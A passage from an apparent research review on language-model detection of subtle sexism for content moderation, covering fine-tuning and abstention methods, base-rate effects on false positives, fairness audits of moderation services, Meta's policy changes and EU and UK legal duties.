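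Detection of victim blaming improved the most. All three models had an F1 of zero for this category at first. Dev and colleagues renamed it "deflection" and then "dismissing", and by the final version F1 was 0.86 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for LLaMA and 0.61 for Mistral. All three now recognised a comment that asked an uncomfortable person whether it was just a misunderstanding. The researchers credit the plainer name, but they also rewrote the definition and added examples.

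The bigger problem is that Dev and colleagues scored each prompt on the same comments they had used to improve it. For example, when the models missed a joke about "Karen's clients", the researchers added a rule about gendered tropes and an example about blondes, and all three models then got the Karen joke right. The final score therefore partly measures how well the prompt fits these 1,440 comments. The researchers doubt that the prompt would work unchanged on Reddit or Stack Overflow.

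### Fine-tuning

Researchers can fine-tune chatbots as well as encoders. *Investigating Large Language Models’ (LLMs) Capabilities for Sexism Detection* (Mut Altin and Saggion, 2025) compares fine-tuning with prompting on Turkish text. A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini did better than the prompts tested, including prompts with examples and step-by-step reasoning.

Two studies on EXIST give enough information to separate recall from false positives. One tests RA-DPO, a training method explained below. In the other, *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) sorted annotators into three groups by how they labelled, mainly how often they called tweets sexist. They then trained one copy of gpt-4.1-mini on each group's labels and combined the three copies' answers by vote. The figures for gpt-4.1-mini are estimates based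 on the published accuracy, F1 and share of "sexist" answers on the English tweets.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o, checklist prompt | 55% | 11% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| gpt-4o, after RA-DPO | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, one-line prompt | about 33% | about 2% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, three trained copies voting | about 90% | about 9% | 2.6 | 0.0 |

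Before training, both models had a high threshold for labelling text sexist, especially gpt-4.1-mini. Training lowered their thresholds and improved their ability to separate sexist from non-sexist text. If training had changed only gpt-4o's threshold, its recall would have risen to about 73 per cent and its false positive rate to about 23 per cent. The trained model had higher recall and a lower false positive rate than that. Some of the improvement may still come from learning that EXIST counts reports of sexism as sexist.

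Smaller models gained less from training. Wang and colleagues tested whether training two models with 3 billion parameters improved results more than changing the threshold. It did not on EXIST, where an untrained Llama 3.2 with a threshold tuned on separate data had a Macro-F1 of 0.604, compared with 0.600 after RA-DPO. It did on EDOS, where the trained Llama scored 0.689 and the untrained one reached only 0.645 even at its best threshold.

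Training can also move a model's threshold for calling a tweet sexist too far in either direction. Mohammadi and colleagues trained each copy further on the tweets that divided the groups, using only its own group's preferences. The copy that then used the sexist label least applied it to 1.5 per cent of tweets, although its annotators had applied it to 21.5 per cent. The copy that used it most applied it to 95 per cent, compared with its annotators' 63.5 per cent. The vote of the three copies was still 87 per cent accurate, so a platform that checked only the vote would have missed the problem. Adding tweets on which the groups agreed kept the copies close to their annotators.

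Training needs only modest computing resources. *Mario at EXIST 2025* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B by training only 1.67 per cent of the parameters, which cut training time by 75 per cent and storage by 98 per cent compared with full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained one of the 3-billion-parameter models with preference pairs in one to two hours on a single accelerator chip. Labelling probably costs more than computing, since six annotators labelled each of the 6,920 posts in EXIST 2023, a total of more than 41,000 judgements.

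### RA-DPO and the option not to answer

Reliability-Aware Direct Preference Optimization (RA-DPO) uses the annotators' level of agreement both to train the model and to decide whether it should answer.

1. For each of 5,536 training posts, the researchers make a preference pair. The majority's label is the chosen answer and the opposite label is the rejected one.
2. They add a second copy of every pair on which at least five of the six annotators agreed, which gives 8,984 training rows. Clear cases therefore count double.
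3. They train the model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method that makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the model.
4. For a new post, they calculate a reliability score. The model answers if the score reaches a cut-off and otherwise leaves the post to a human.

The training in step 3 minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [h(chosen) − h(rejected)])

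where h(y) is the logarithm of the trained model's probability for answer y divided by the frozen copy's probability, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly the training holds the model near the frozen copy.

The reliability score is

R = w₁ × confidence + w₂ × agreement + w₃ × (1 − token uncertainty)

Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer. Agreement is the share of annotators who chose the majority label, from 0.5 for a three-three split to 1. Token uncertainty comes from a separate model's word probabilities. The researchers set the weights by testing how well each part predicts a correct answer. For gpt-4o, the weights were 0.15 for confidence, 0.83 for agreement and 0.03 for token uncertainty, so R depends mostly on agreement. If the confidence is 0.95 and the token uncertainty 0.5, R is 0.98 for a unanimous post, 0.70 for a four-two split and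 0.57 for a three-three split.

The double counting in step 2 made no clear difference. On gpt-4o, Macro-F1 was 0.826 for RA-DPO, 0.821 for ordinary DPO, 0.820 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.814 for DPO on a random half of the pairs, a statistical tie. Training on only the 665 evenly split posts lowered the score from 0.724 to 0.653.

Declining to answer had a larger effect. When gpt-4o answered only the half of the posts with the highest R, its accuracy rose from 83 to 96 per cent. But R included the votes of six real annotators, which a platform wouldn't have for a new comment. With agreement estimated from the text instead, accuracy was 89 per cent. An ordinary fine-tuned gpt-4o that used only its own confidence reached 95 per cent, so the simpler method was better when no votes were available.

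Part of the gain is also automatic, because removing evenly split posts removes labels that are close to arbitrary. The researchers' rule selected a cut-off of only 0.526, low enough for the model to answer the evenly split post in the example above. At that cut-off, the model answered 99 per cent of posts, with 84 per cent accuracy.

When the model left half the posts unanswered, these included 59 to 66 per cent of the posts in each category of sexism, and none of the 143 posts that no annotator had put in a category. Sending the unanswered posts to reviewers could reduce misses if the reviewers recognise sexism that the model does not, but people often overlook benevolent sexism too. The reviewers would also have to read half of all the posts. Wang and colleagues report accuracy for the answered posts, but not recall or false positives.

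### A debate among expert roles

*When in Doubt, Consult* sends uncertain comments to other models instead of people. A fine-tuned Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters labels each comment and gives a confidence score. If the score is too low, a larger model plays six roles: a layperson, a linguist, a psychologist, a legal expert, a gender studies expert and a victim of sexism. Each role gives a label and a reason, reads the others' opinions and may revise its answer. The larger model then summarises the debate, and another model makes the final decision.

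On the yes-or-no task in EDOS, the small classifier's Macro-F1 was 0.78 after basic fine-tuning. Additional training data, more weight for rare labels and a tuned threshold raised it to 0.90, and the debate added only another 0.02. The paper doesn't report recall and false positives separately for EDOS, so it is unclear whether the debate reduced misses, false positives or both.

It does report results for the implicit subcategories, but only on the task of naming the type of sexism in comments already labelled sexist. The table shows F1 scores with two different models in the expert roles.

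| Subcategory | Test comments | Before debate | Qwen as experts | Llama as experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Casual gendered slurs | 182 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 3.2 Gender differences and stereotypes | 119 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 3.3 Backhanded compliments | 18 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 3.4 Condescending explanations or advice | 14 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 4.1 Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 21 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
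| 4.2 Supporting systemic discrimination | 73 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The gain for stereotypes is the most convincing because it was measured on 119 comments. The near-perfect scores for compliments and condescending advice are based on 32 comments in total, and they are surprisingly high given how often the human annotators disagreed about these types. Memorised labels are one possible explanation, since EDOS is public.

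The debate made the results worse for both kinds of prejudiced discussion. The researchers suggest that the small classifier had learned the annotators' exact boundaries, such as where good-faith debate about women's rights ends, and that the expert roles applied different standards. A debate with six roles takes nine model calls for every comment the classifier passes on, most of them to models with about 70 billion parameters.

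### Do the gains carry over to new text and to subtle sexism?

The studies that fine-tuned models on EXIST or EDOS tested them on other comments from the same datasets. Wang and colleagues used both datasets but trained a separate model for each. These studies show that a model can learn the standard of one group of annotators, but they don't show whether it would catch more sexism on a platform it had not trained on. The survey of abuse detection reports that training on HateCOT, a set of more than 52,000 examples with written explanations, helps models with unfamiliar kinds of abuse, but that result isn't specific to sexism.

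Fine-tuning may also help least where subtle sexism is most common. On the 426 EXIST posts where at least five of six annotators agreed, it raised gpt-4o's accuracy from about 82 per cent to between 91 and 94 per cent. On the 266 more contested posts, accuracy rose only from 61 per cent to between 63 and 67 per cent. However, not all contested posts are subtle, and their labels are less certain.

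The best evidence that models can better distinguish implicitly hateful text from harmless text comes from a study of hate speech against several groups. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a moderator. In uncertain cases, the moderator received input from a second copy of the model, which answered as a member of the targeted group using background from Wikipedia. They tested the system on 100 texts about each of six groups, including women. The texts came from ToxiGen, a dataset in which nearly all the hateful texts are implicit.

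Recall averaged 75 per cent, compared with 42 to 59 per cent for a plain prompt, a prompt with examples and step-by-step reasoning. The balanced accuracy of 0.86 implies a false positive rate of about 3 per cent, so a lower threshold is unlikely to explain the gain. However, the moderator knew in advance which group each text was about, and a language model had written the texts. A real comment that belittles women without mentioning them would be a harder test.

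## Who is harmed when moderation gets subtle sexism wrong?

A moderation system harms women when it misses sexist comments that demean them, and it harms commenters when it flags their harmless comments. The number of people harmed in each way depends heavily on how rare sexism is.

### One million comments

Suppose a platform checks one million comments, of which 1 per cent are implicitly sexist and the rest are harmless. The table uses error rates for WizardLM and Mistral from Guo and colleagues, and error rates for two newer models from the tests on parliamentary speeches and Arabic comments. Those two tests covered all kinds of sexism and used different material, so the table illustrates the effect of sexist comments being rare and doesn't rank the models.

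| Model | Sexist comments caught, of 10,000 | Harmless comments flagged, of 990,000 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM | 4,000 | 251,000 | 1.6% |
| Mistral | 8,100 | 69,000 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4,500 | 38,000 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8,900 | 267,000 | 3% |

Mistral catches four in five of the sexist comments, yet nine in ten of its flags are wrong. There are 99 harmless comments for every sexist one, so a small error rate on the harmless comments outweighs a high success rate on the others. If p is the share of comments that are sexist, then

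share of flags that are correct = p × recall / [p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate]

Mistral would have to cut its false positive rate from 7 per cent to 0.8 per cent, without losing any recall, for half of its flags to be correct. Even if a model caught every sexist comment, only half of its flags would be correct if it also flagged 1 per cent of the harmless comments.

The platform could raise Mistral's threshold instead. If a miss and a false alarm count equally, the best threshold (c) for this mixture of comments is about 2.0, compared with 0.3 in the original test. Assuming the bell-curve model still holds at that threshold, Mistral would catch about 2,200 sexist comments and wrongly flag about 900 harmless ones. Most flags would be correct, but 78 per cent of the sexist comments would stay up.

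These figures are probably too pessimistic for an ordinary platform. The non-sexist comments in EDOS came from Gab and the manosphere, and many of them attack other groups. Ordinary posts, such as recipes and football scores, should cause fewer false alarms. When Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o on comments about code, it flagged only 0.6 per cent of the neutral ones. At that rate, and with the same recall of 77 per cent, 56 per cent of the flags in the example would be correct. But the researchers had tuned the prompt on the same comments, and some of the sexism was overt.

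Whether one correct flag in ten is good enough depends on what a platform does with flagged comments. If human reviewers checked Mistral's flags, they would read 77,000 comments instead of a million and still see most of the sexist ones. If the platform deleted flagged comments automatically, it would remove more than eight harmless comments for each sexist one. WizardLM would be of little use either way, since 1.6 per cent of the comments it flags are sexist, compared with 1 per cent of all comments.

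### What equal treatment would mean

The totals don't show whether the errors fall equally on different groups. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited commercial moderation services with a standard called equality of odds. A system meets it if, for any two groups A and B,

P(flag | hateful, A) = P(flag | hateful, B)

P(flag | harmless, A) = P(flag | harmless, B)

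The first condition requires equal recall across groups, and the second requires equal false positive rates. The groups can be the people a comment is about or the people who write it. If recall is lower for hate against women than for hate against Muslims, women get less protection. If the false positive rate is higher for one dialect, moderation removes more of its speakers' harmless comments.

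Even if a model has the same error rates in every forum, its flags are less reliable where implicit sexism is rarer. About 10 per cent of Mistral's flags would be correct in a forum where 1 per cent of comments are implicitly sexist, compared with about 50 per cent in a forum where 8 per cent are. Moderators who learned to trust the flags in the second forum would wrongly remove many comments in the first.

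### Are women less protected than other groups?

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. They used two datasets of mostly implicit hate, ToxiGen and SBIC, and two of mostly explicit hate, Civil Comments and HateXplain. Each cell below gives the share of hateful texts the service missed, then the share of harmless texts it wrongly flagged.

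| Service | ToxiGen (implicit) | SBIC (implicit) | Civil Comments (explicit) | HateXplain (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 52% / 7% | 25% / 13% | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% |
| Google Natural Language | 36% / 39% | 22% / 50% | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% |
| Microsoft Azure | 64% / 16% | 42% / 32% | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 33% or 54% / 6% | 53% / 9% | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% |
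| Perspective | 75% / 1% | 55% / 22% | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% |

OpenAI has two figures for ToxiGen because its published miss rate is 33 per cent, but its published accuracy implies a miss rate of about 54 per cent. With either figure, every service missed a larger share of the hate in both implicit datasets than in either explicit one. The datasets also differ in length and source, so subtlety may not explain the whole gap.

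Perspective missed 75 per cent of the hateful texts largely because its threshold was high. Its d′ on ToxiGen was 1.6 and its c was 1.5, so it separated hateful from harmless texts moderately well but rarely labelled anything hateful. A platform could catch many of the texts it missed by lowering the cut-off, though this would also produce more false alarms. Google's service had a c close to zero and a d′ of only 0.7, so no cut-off would make it reliable on this material.

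The audit also masked individual words and measured how the score changed, to find which words drove the errors. In ToxiGen, positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "respect" pushed hateful texts towards a harmless score. Moderation might miss backhanded compliments to women for the same reason, though this analysis pooled hate against all groups.

Hartmann and colleagues report that women consistently received the most accurate moderation of the eight groups they compared. Accuracy here is roughly the chance that a service scores a hateful text above a harmless one, in a sample where half the texts concern the group. But when the published scores are averaged over the five services, women come first only on ToxiGen, with 0.81 against 0.67 for LGBTQIA+ people. They come second on HateXplain and third on Civil Comments. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's service did worse on women than on any other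 group. The researchers also didn't examine overlapping identities, so a good average for women could hide poor results for Black or Muslim women.

A cleaner comparison changes only the group named in a sentence. When the researchers replaced the names of dominant groups with those of marginalised ones, the hate scores usually rose, but only slightly for women. The rise for "gay" was much larger, at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. These services therefore treated the mere mention of women as a weak sign of hate.

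Wang and Song found the opposite problem when they swapped groups in openly hateful sentences. Hy4 Preview would miss about 830 more such statements in 10,000 about women than in 10,000 about other groups. But MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed almost none, so unequal protection of women isn't a general property of language models.

Fasching and Lelkes also found that the systems scored hateful sentences about gender groups almost as high as those about racial groups, with averages of 0.77 and 0.79. The averages were 0.82 for sexual orientation and 0.56 for level of education.

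None of these comparisons used subtle sexism alone. A fair test would need equally subtle statements about women and other groups, and swapping the group names often won't produce them. For example, calling women fragile blooms plays on a stereotype about women, but the same phrase makes no sense applied to Muslims or Latinos. Unequal protection against subtle sexism is still an inference from findings about hate speech in general.

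### People who object to sexism

People who speak out against sexism often quote it, name it or answer in the same angry tone. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* tested whether models can tell such speech from sexism. The researchers collected 2022 tweets about 38 women in the UK Parliament, posted around events such as a Mail on Sunday story alleging that Angela Rayner crossed and uncrossed her legs to distract Boris Johnson. Annotators labelled 1,343 tweets as sexist, anti-sexist or neither, and five small open models classified them using four kinds of prompt.

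Mistral had the best Macro-F1, 0.54, using a prompt with no examples. Its accuracy was 82 per cent, but its recall averaged over the three labels was only 52 per cent. Since most of the tweets were neither sexist nor anti-sexist, these figures imply that Mistral correctly labelled only about a third of the tweets that were. The best Macro-F1 was 0.51 for Flan-T5, 0.41 for Llama 3.1, 0.32 for Gemma and 0.18 for Qwen.

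Some labels reversed the meaning of the post. One tweet said that many Conservatives were so terrified of a woman MP that they had resorted to misogynist slurs, and a model labelled it sexist. A sarcastic reply that an MP was at least "the right gender" was labelled anti-sexist. In at least some runs, so was a suggestion that an MP bring a whip to Prime Minister's Questions.

The models were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Predictive entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was nearly the same for every label and every prompt, so a platform couldn't use it to choose which tweets to send for human review.

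The study shows that this confusion happens, but it doesn't give a reliable rate. Its average scores don't separate anti-sexist tweets that a model labeled sexist from those it labeled "neither", and only the first group would be at risk of removal. For 510 of the tweets, the study also took votes from three annotators and chose the label with the *fewest* votes, so a tweet with one "sexist" vote and two "neither" votes was labeled sexist. On tweets that split the annotators, a model could therefore agree with the majority and still be marked wrong.

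GPT-5.6 Terra's false alarms on Arabic comments included a few replies that argued against sexism. Hartmann and colleagues inspected 928 false alarms by commercial services and classed 6 to 9 per cent of each service's errors as counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate. These percentages don't show what proportion of all counter-speech the services flagged.

The EXIST label for sexism also covers posts that report or criticise sexism. If a platform trained a model on those labels and deleted every post the model flagged, it would delete women's posts reporting harassment even when the model worked as trained.

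#### Other speakers at risk

Women who reclaim an insult face a similar risk, as WildGuard's results on reclaimed slurs showed. Religious speakers may be affected too, because GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged some advice about modest dress.

The evidence on dialect comes mostly from studies of hate speech and toxicity in general. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate labels than features of white-aligned English. In their own audit, dialect accounted for 1 to 7 per cent of each service's false alarms. For sexism, Bazaid and Zubiaga compared three Arabic dialects, but they used different comments and annotators for each, so a difference in error rates could come from the dialect, the comments or the annotators. Nobody has shown that a sexism detector treats the same remark differently in another dialect.

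### When the outcome depends on the model

The effect of model choice on detecting implicit sexism is well measured, at least for older models. WizardLM and Mistral were tested on the same comments. At the recall each achieved, WizardLM would leave up about 6,000 of the 10,000 sexist comments in the example, and Mistral about 1,900. The women targeted by those comments would have no way of knowing that choosing Mistral over WizardLM would have removed about 4,000 more.

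*xList-Hate* (2026) says multiple studies have found that language models disagree markedly about hate speech in general. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the cut-off, the score above which a model flags a text. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that the cut-off is 0.40 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.629 for Mistral's. Neither company documents how it chose its cut-off. General chatbots, when asked for both a score and a yes-or-no verdict, didn't use a fixed cut-off. The score at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to answer "yes" varied with the group mentioned in the sentence, and the other chatbots varied in the same way.

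In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) conclude that safety alignment alone is a poor way to understand the differences between models, and argue for looking at how much censorship each model applies as deployed.

Errors in one popular moderation service can also affect many sites. Perspective handled about 500 million requests a day in 2021, for customers that included the New York Times. If such a service overlooks patronising remarks about women, women who move to another site that uses it may still encounter remarks like these.

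### What platforms automate and what they forbid

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is moving content moderation to language models. In March 2026 it announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools build on large language models. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, such models have already replaced half of all human review requests. Meta plans to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

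The stated purpose of this change is to catch severe violations such as scams and illegal content (Meta, 2026), not subtle sexism. Human experts still write the policies, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), so the models apply Meta's rules, which differ a great deal from the EDOS definition of sexism.

#### Meta's rules on remarks about women

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans direct attacks on people because of characteristics that include sex and gender identity. Futurism's *Regressive Tendencies* (2025) reported that on January 7, 2025, Meta deleted several prohibitions, including the one on calling women household objects or property. The change log shows that Meta also dropped a ban on saying one group is better than another, which had used the claim that males are superior to females as its example.

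The table applies the current wording to some typical remarks. It is a reading of the text, and Meta's reviewers might decide differently.

| Remark | Position under the written rules |
|---|---|
| Women are animals | Forbidden as dehumanising |
| Women are born less intelligent than men | Forbidden as an unsupported comparison of inherent intellect |
| Companies should not employ women | Forbidden as economic exclusion |
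| Women should not be soldiers, police officers or teachers | Expressly allowed |
| Men are superior to women | Specific ban deleted in 2025 |
| Women are fragile blooms that need cherishing | No matching ban |
| Discrimination against women does not exist | No matching ban |

Deleting a ban doesn't necessarily allow everything it covered. For example, a post that calls women property could still break the rule against insults about worthlessness. Some of the permissions also existed before the public text included them. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, says unpublished guidance already allowed calls for gender-based exclusion from sports and bathrooms before January 2025.

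Labelling the last two remarks "not sexist" would count as a miss on EDOS, but a moderator applying Meta's rules would leave both up. A miss is a moderation failure only if the platform forbids the remark. Otherwise, anyone who objects is objecting to the policy, and a better classifier wouldn't resolve that. "Is this sexist?" is therefore the wrong prompt for a moderation system, because it combines a judgement about meaning with one about what the platform permits.

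Rules can also fail to cover everything they were meant to cover. The Oversight Board's *Image of gender based violence* (2024) concerns a 2021 Facebook post that mocked a woman with visible injuries from an attack. Meta had left the post up and later accepted that it broke the rules on bullying. But the Board found a gap in those rules, which seemed to allow posts that praise, justify or mock gender-based violence when nobody can identify the victim. A classifier that applied the rules accurately would have had the same gap.

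Meta allows people to repeat hateful speech to condemn it if their intention is clear, but may remove the post if it is unclear. Anti-sexist speakers who quote sexism therefore depend on a person or model to judge their intention correctly, and the small models in the UK study were bad at this.

#### Legal duties

European law mainly covers illegal content. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act and its code of conduct on illegal hate speech assign responsibilities for such content, but that definitions of hate speech differ between laws, platforms and researchers. Meta lets users in the EU request the removal of posts they believe break their country's hate speech laws. A patronising compliment is unlikely to be illegal, though a threat against women may well be. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also focuses on illegal content and material harmful to children,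 but it provides for the largest services to offer adults tools to avoid abuse based on characteristics such as sex.

The Digital Services Act may help more with subtle sexism by letting outsiders measure moderation errors. Article 40(4) gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms so that they can study systemic risks. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective fell outside this provision because it comes from Jigsaw, a Google offshoot, and isn't a very large platform. They had to audit it by submitting texts and reading the scores it returned.

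Platforms' own statistics can leave out the sexist posts that moderation misses. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) refers to data on enforcement precision, or how often Meta's actions against posts were correct. A platform could raise its precision by acting only on the most blatant posts, even though more sexism would stay up.

### The case against removal, and milder responses

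The practical argument for leaving subtle sexism up starts with the number of posts that filters remove by mistake. The Blaze, a conservative US outlet, quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that filters which wrongly censor just 1 per cent of posts affect millions of people. The base-rate example supports this concern, which is especially strong for subtle sexism because a classifier has no obvious words to rely on.

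A ban on everything that EDOS annotators call sexist would also be open to objection even if a classifier could enforce it perfectly. People argue on political and religious grounds about whether women should serve in combat and whether men and women differ by nature, and the ban would forbid one side of some of these arguments. Meta says it makes several of its exceptions to leave room for such discussion. People who dispute the annotators' definition of sexism could not use examples to make their case.

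But leaving sexism up can silence people too. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* cites research finding that online hostility had driven many women's voices out of UK politics. Hartmann and colleagues warn that both kinds of error can make people leave a platform, because users lose trust when abuse goes unaddressed and start to censor themselves when their legitimate posts are removed. The free-expression argument therefore needs to compare the speech lost through wrongful removals with the speech lost when sexism stays up.

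In the example, Mistral flags 8.6 harmless comments for each sexist one, so automatic removal does more good than harm only if leaving up a sexist comment is more than 8.6 times as bad as deleting a harmless one. For WizardLM, it would have to be more than 62 times as bad. Few people would accept either ratio for a backhanded compliment, although many would for a credible threat.

A milder response is easier to justify because each mistake does less harm. Hartmann and colleagues list several that platforms already use, such as warning labels, age limits, temporary holds and not recommending a post. If not recommending a harmless comment does a tenth of the harm of deleting it, a platform would be justified in taking that step on Mistral's flags whenever the benefit of limiting a sexist comment was at least 0.86 times the harm of one wrongful deletion. But writers may never notice that a platform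 has reduced their audience, in which case they can't appeal.

Human review is another option, and Jigsaw advises against fully automatic use of Perspective. A platform can show reviewers every comment with its score, or only those close to the cut-off. Showing only the close ones takes less reviewer time, but it misses sexist comments that the model scores very low because it fails to detect the implication. Reviewers also tend to defer to a tool's recommendation (automation bias). *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) favours putting humans first because current models perform poorly on implicit gender and racial bias. Reviewers need training too, since one who overlooks the same sexism as the model will confirm its answer.
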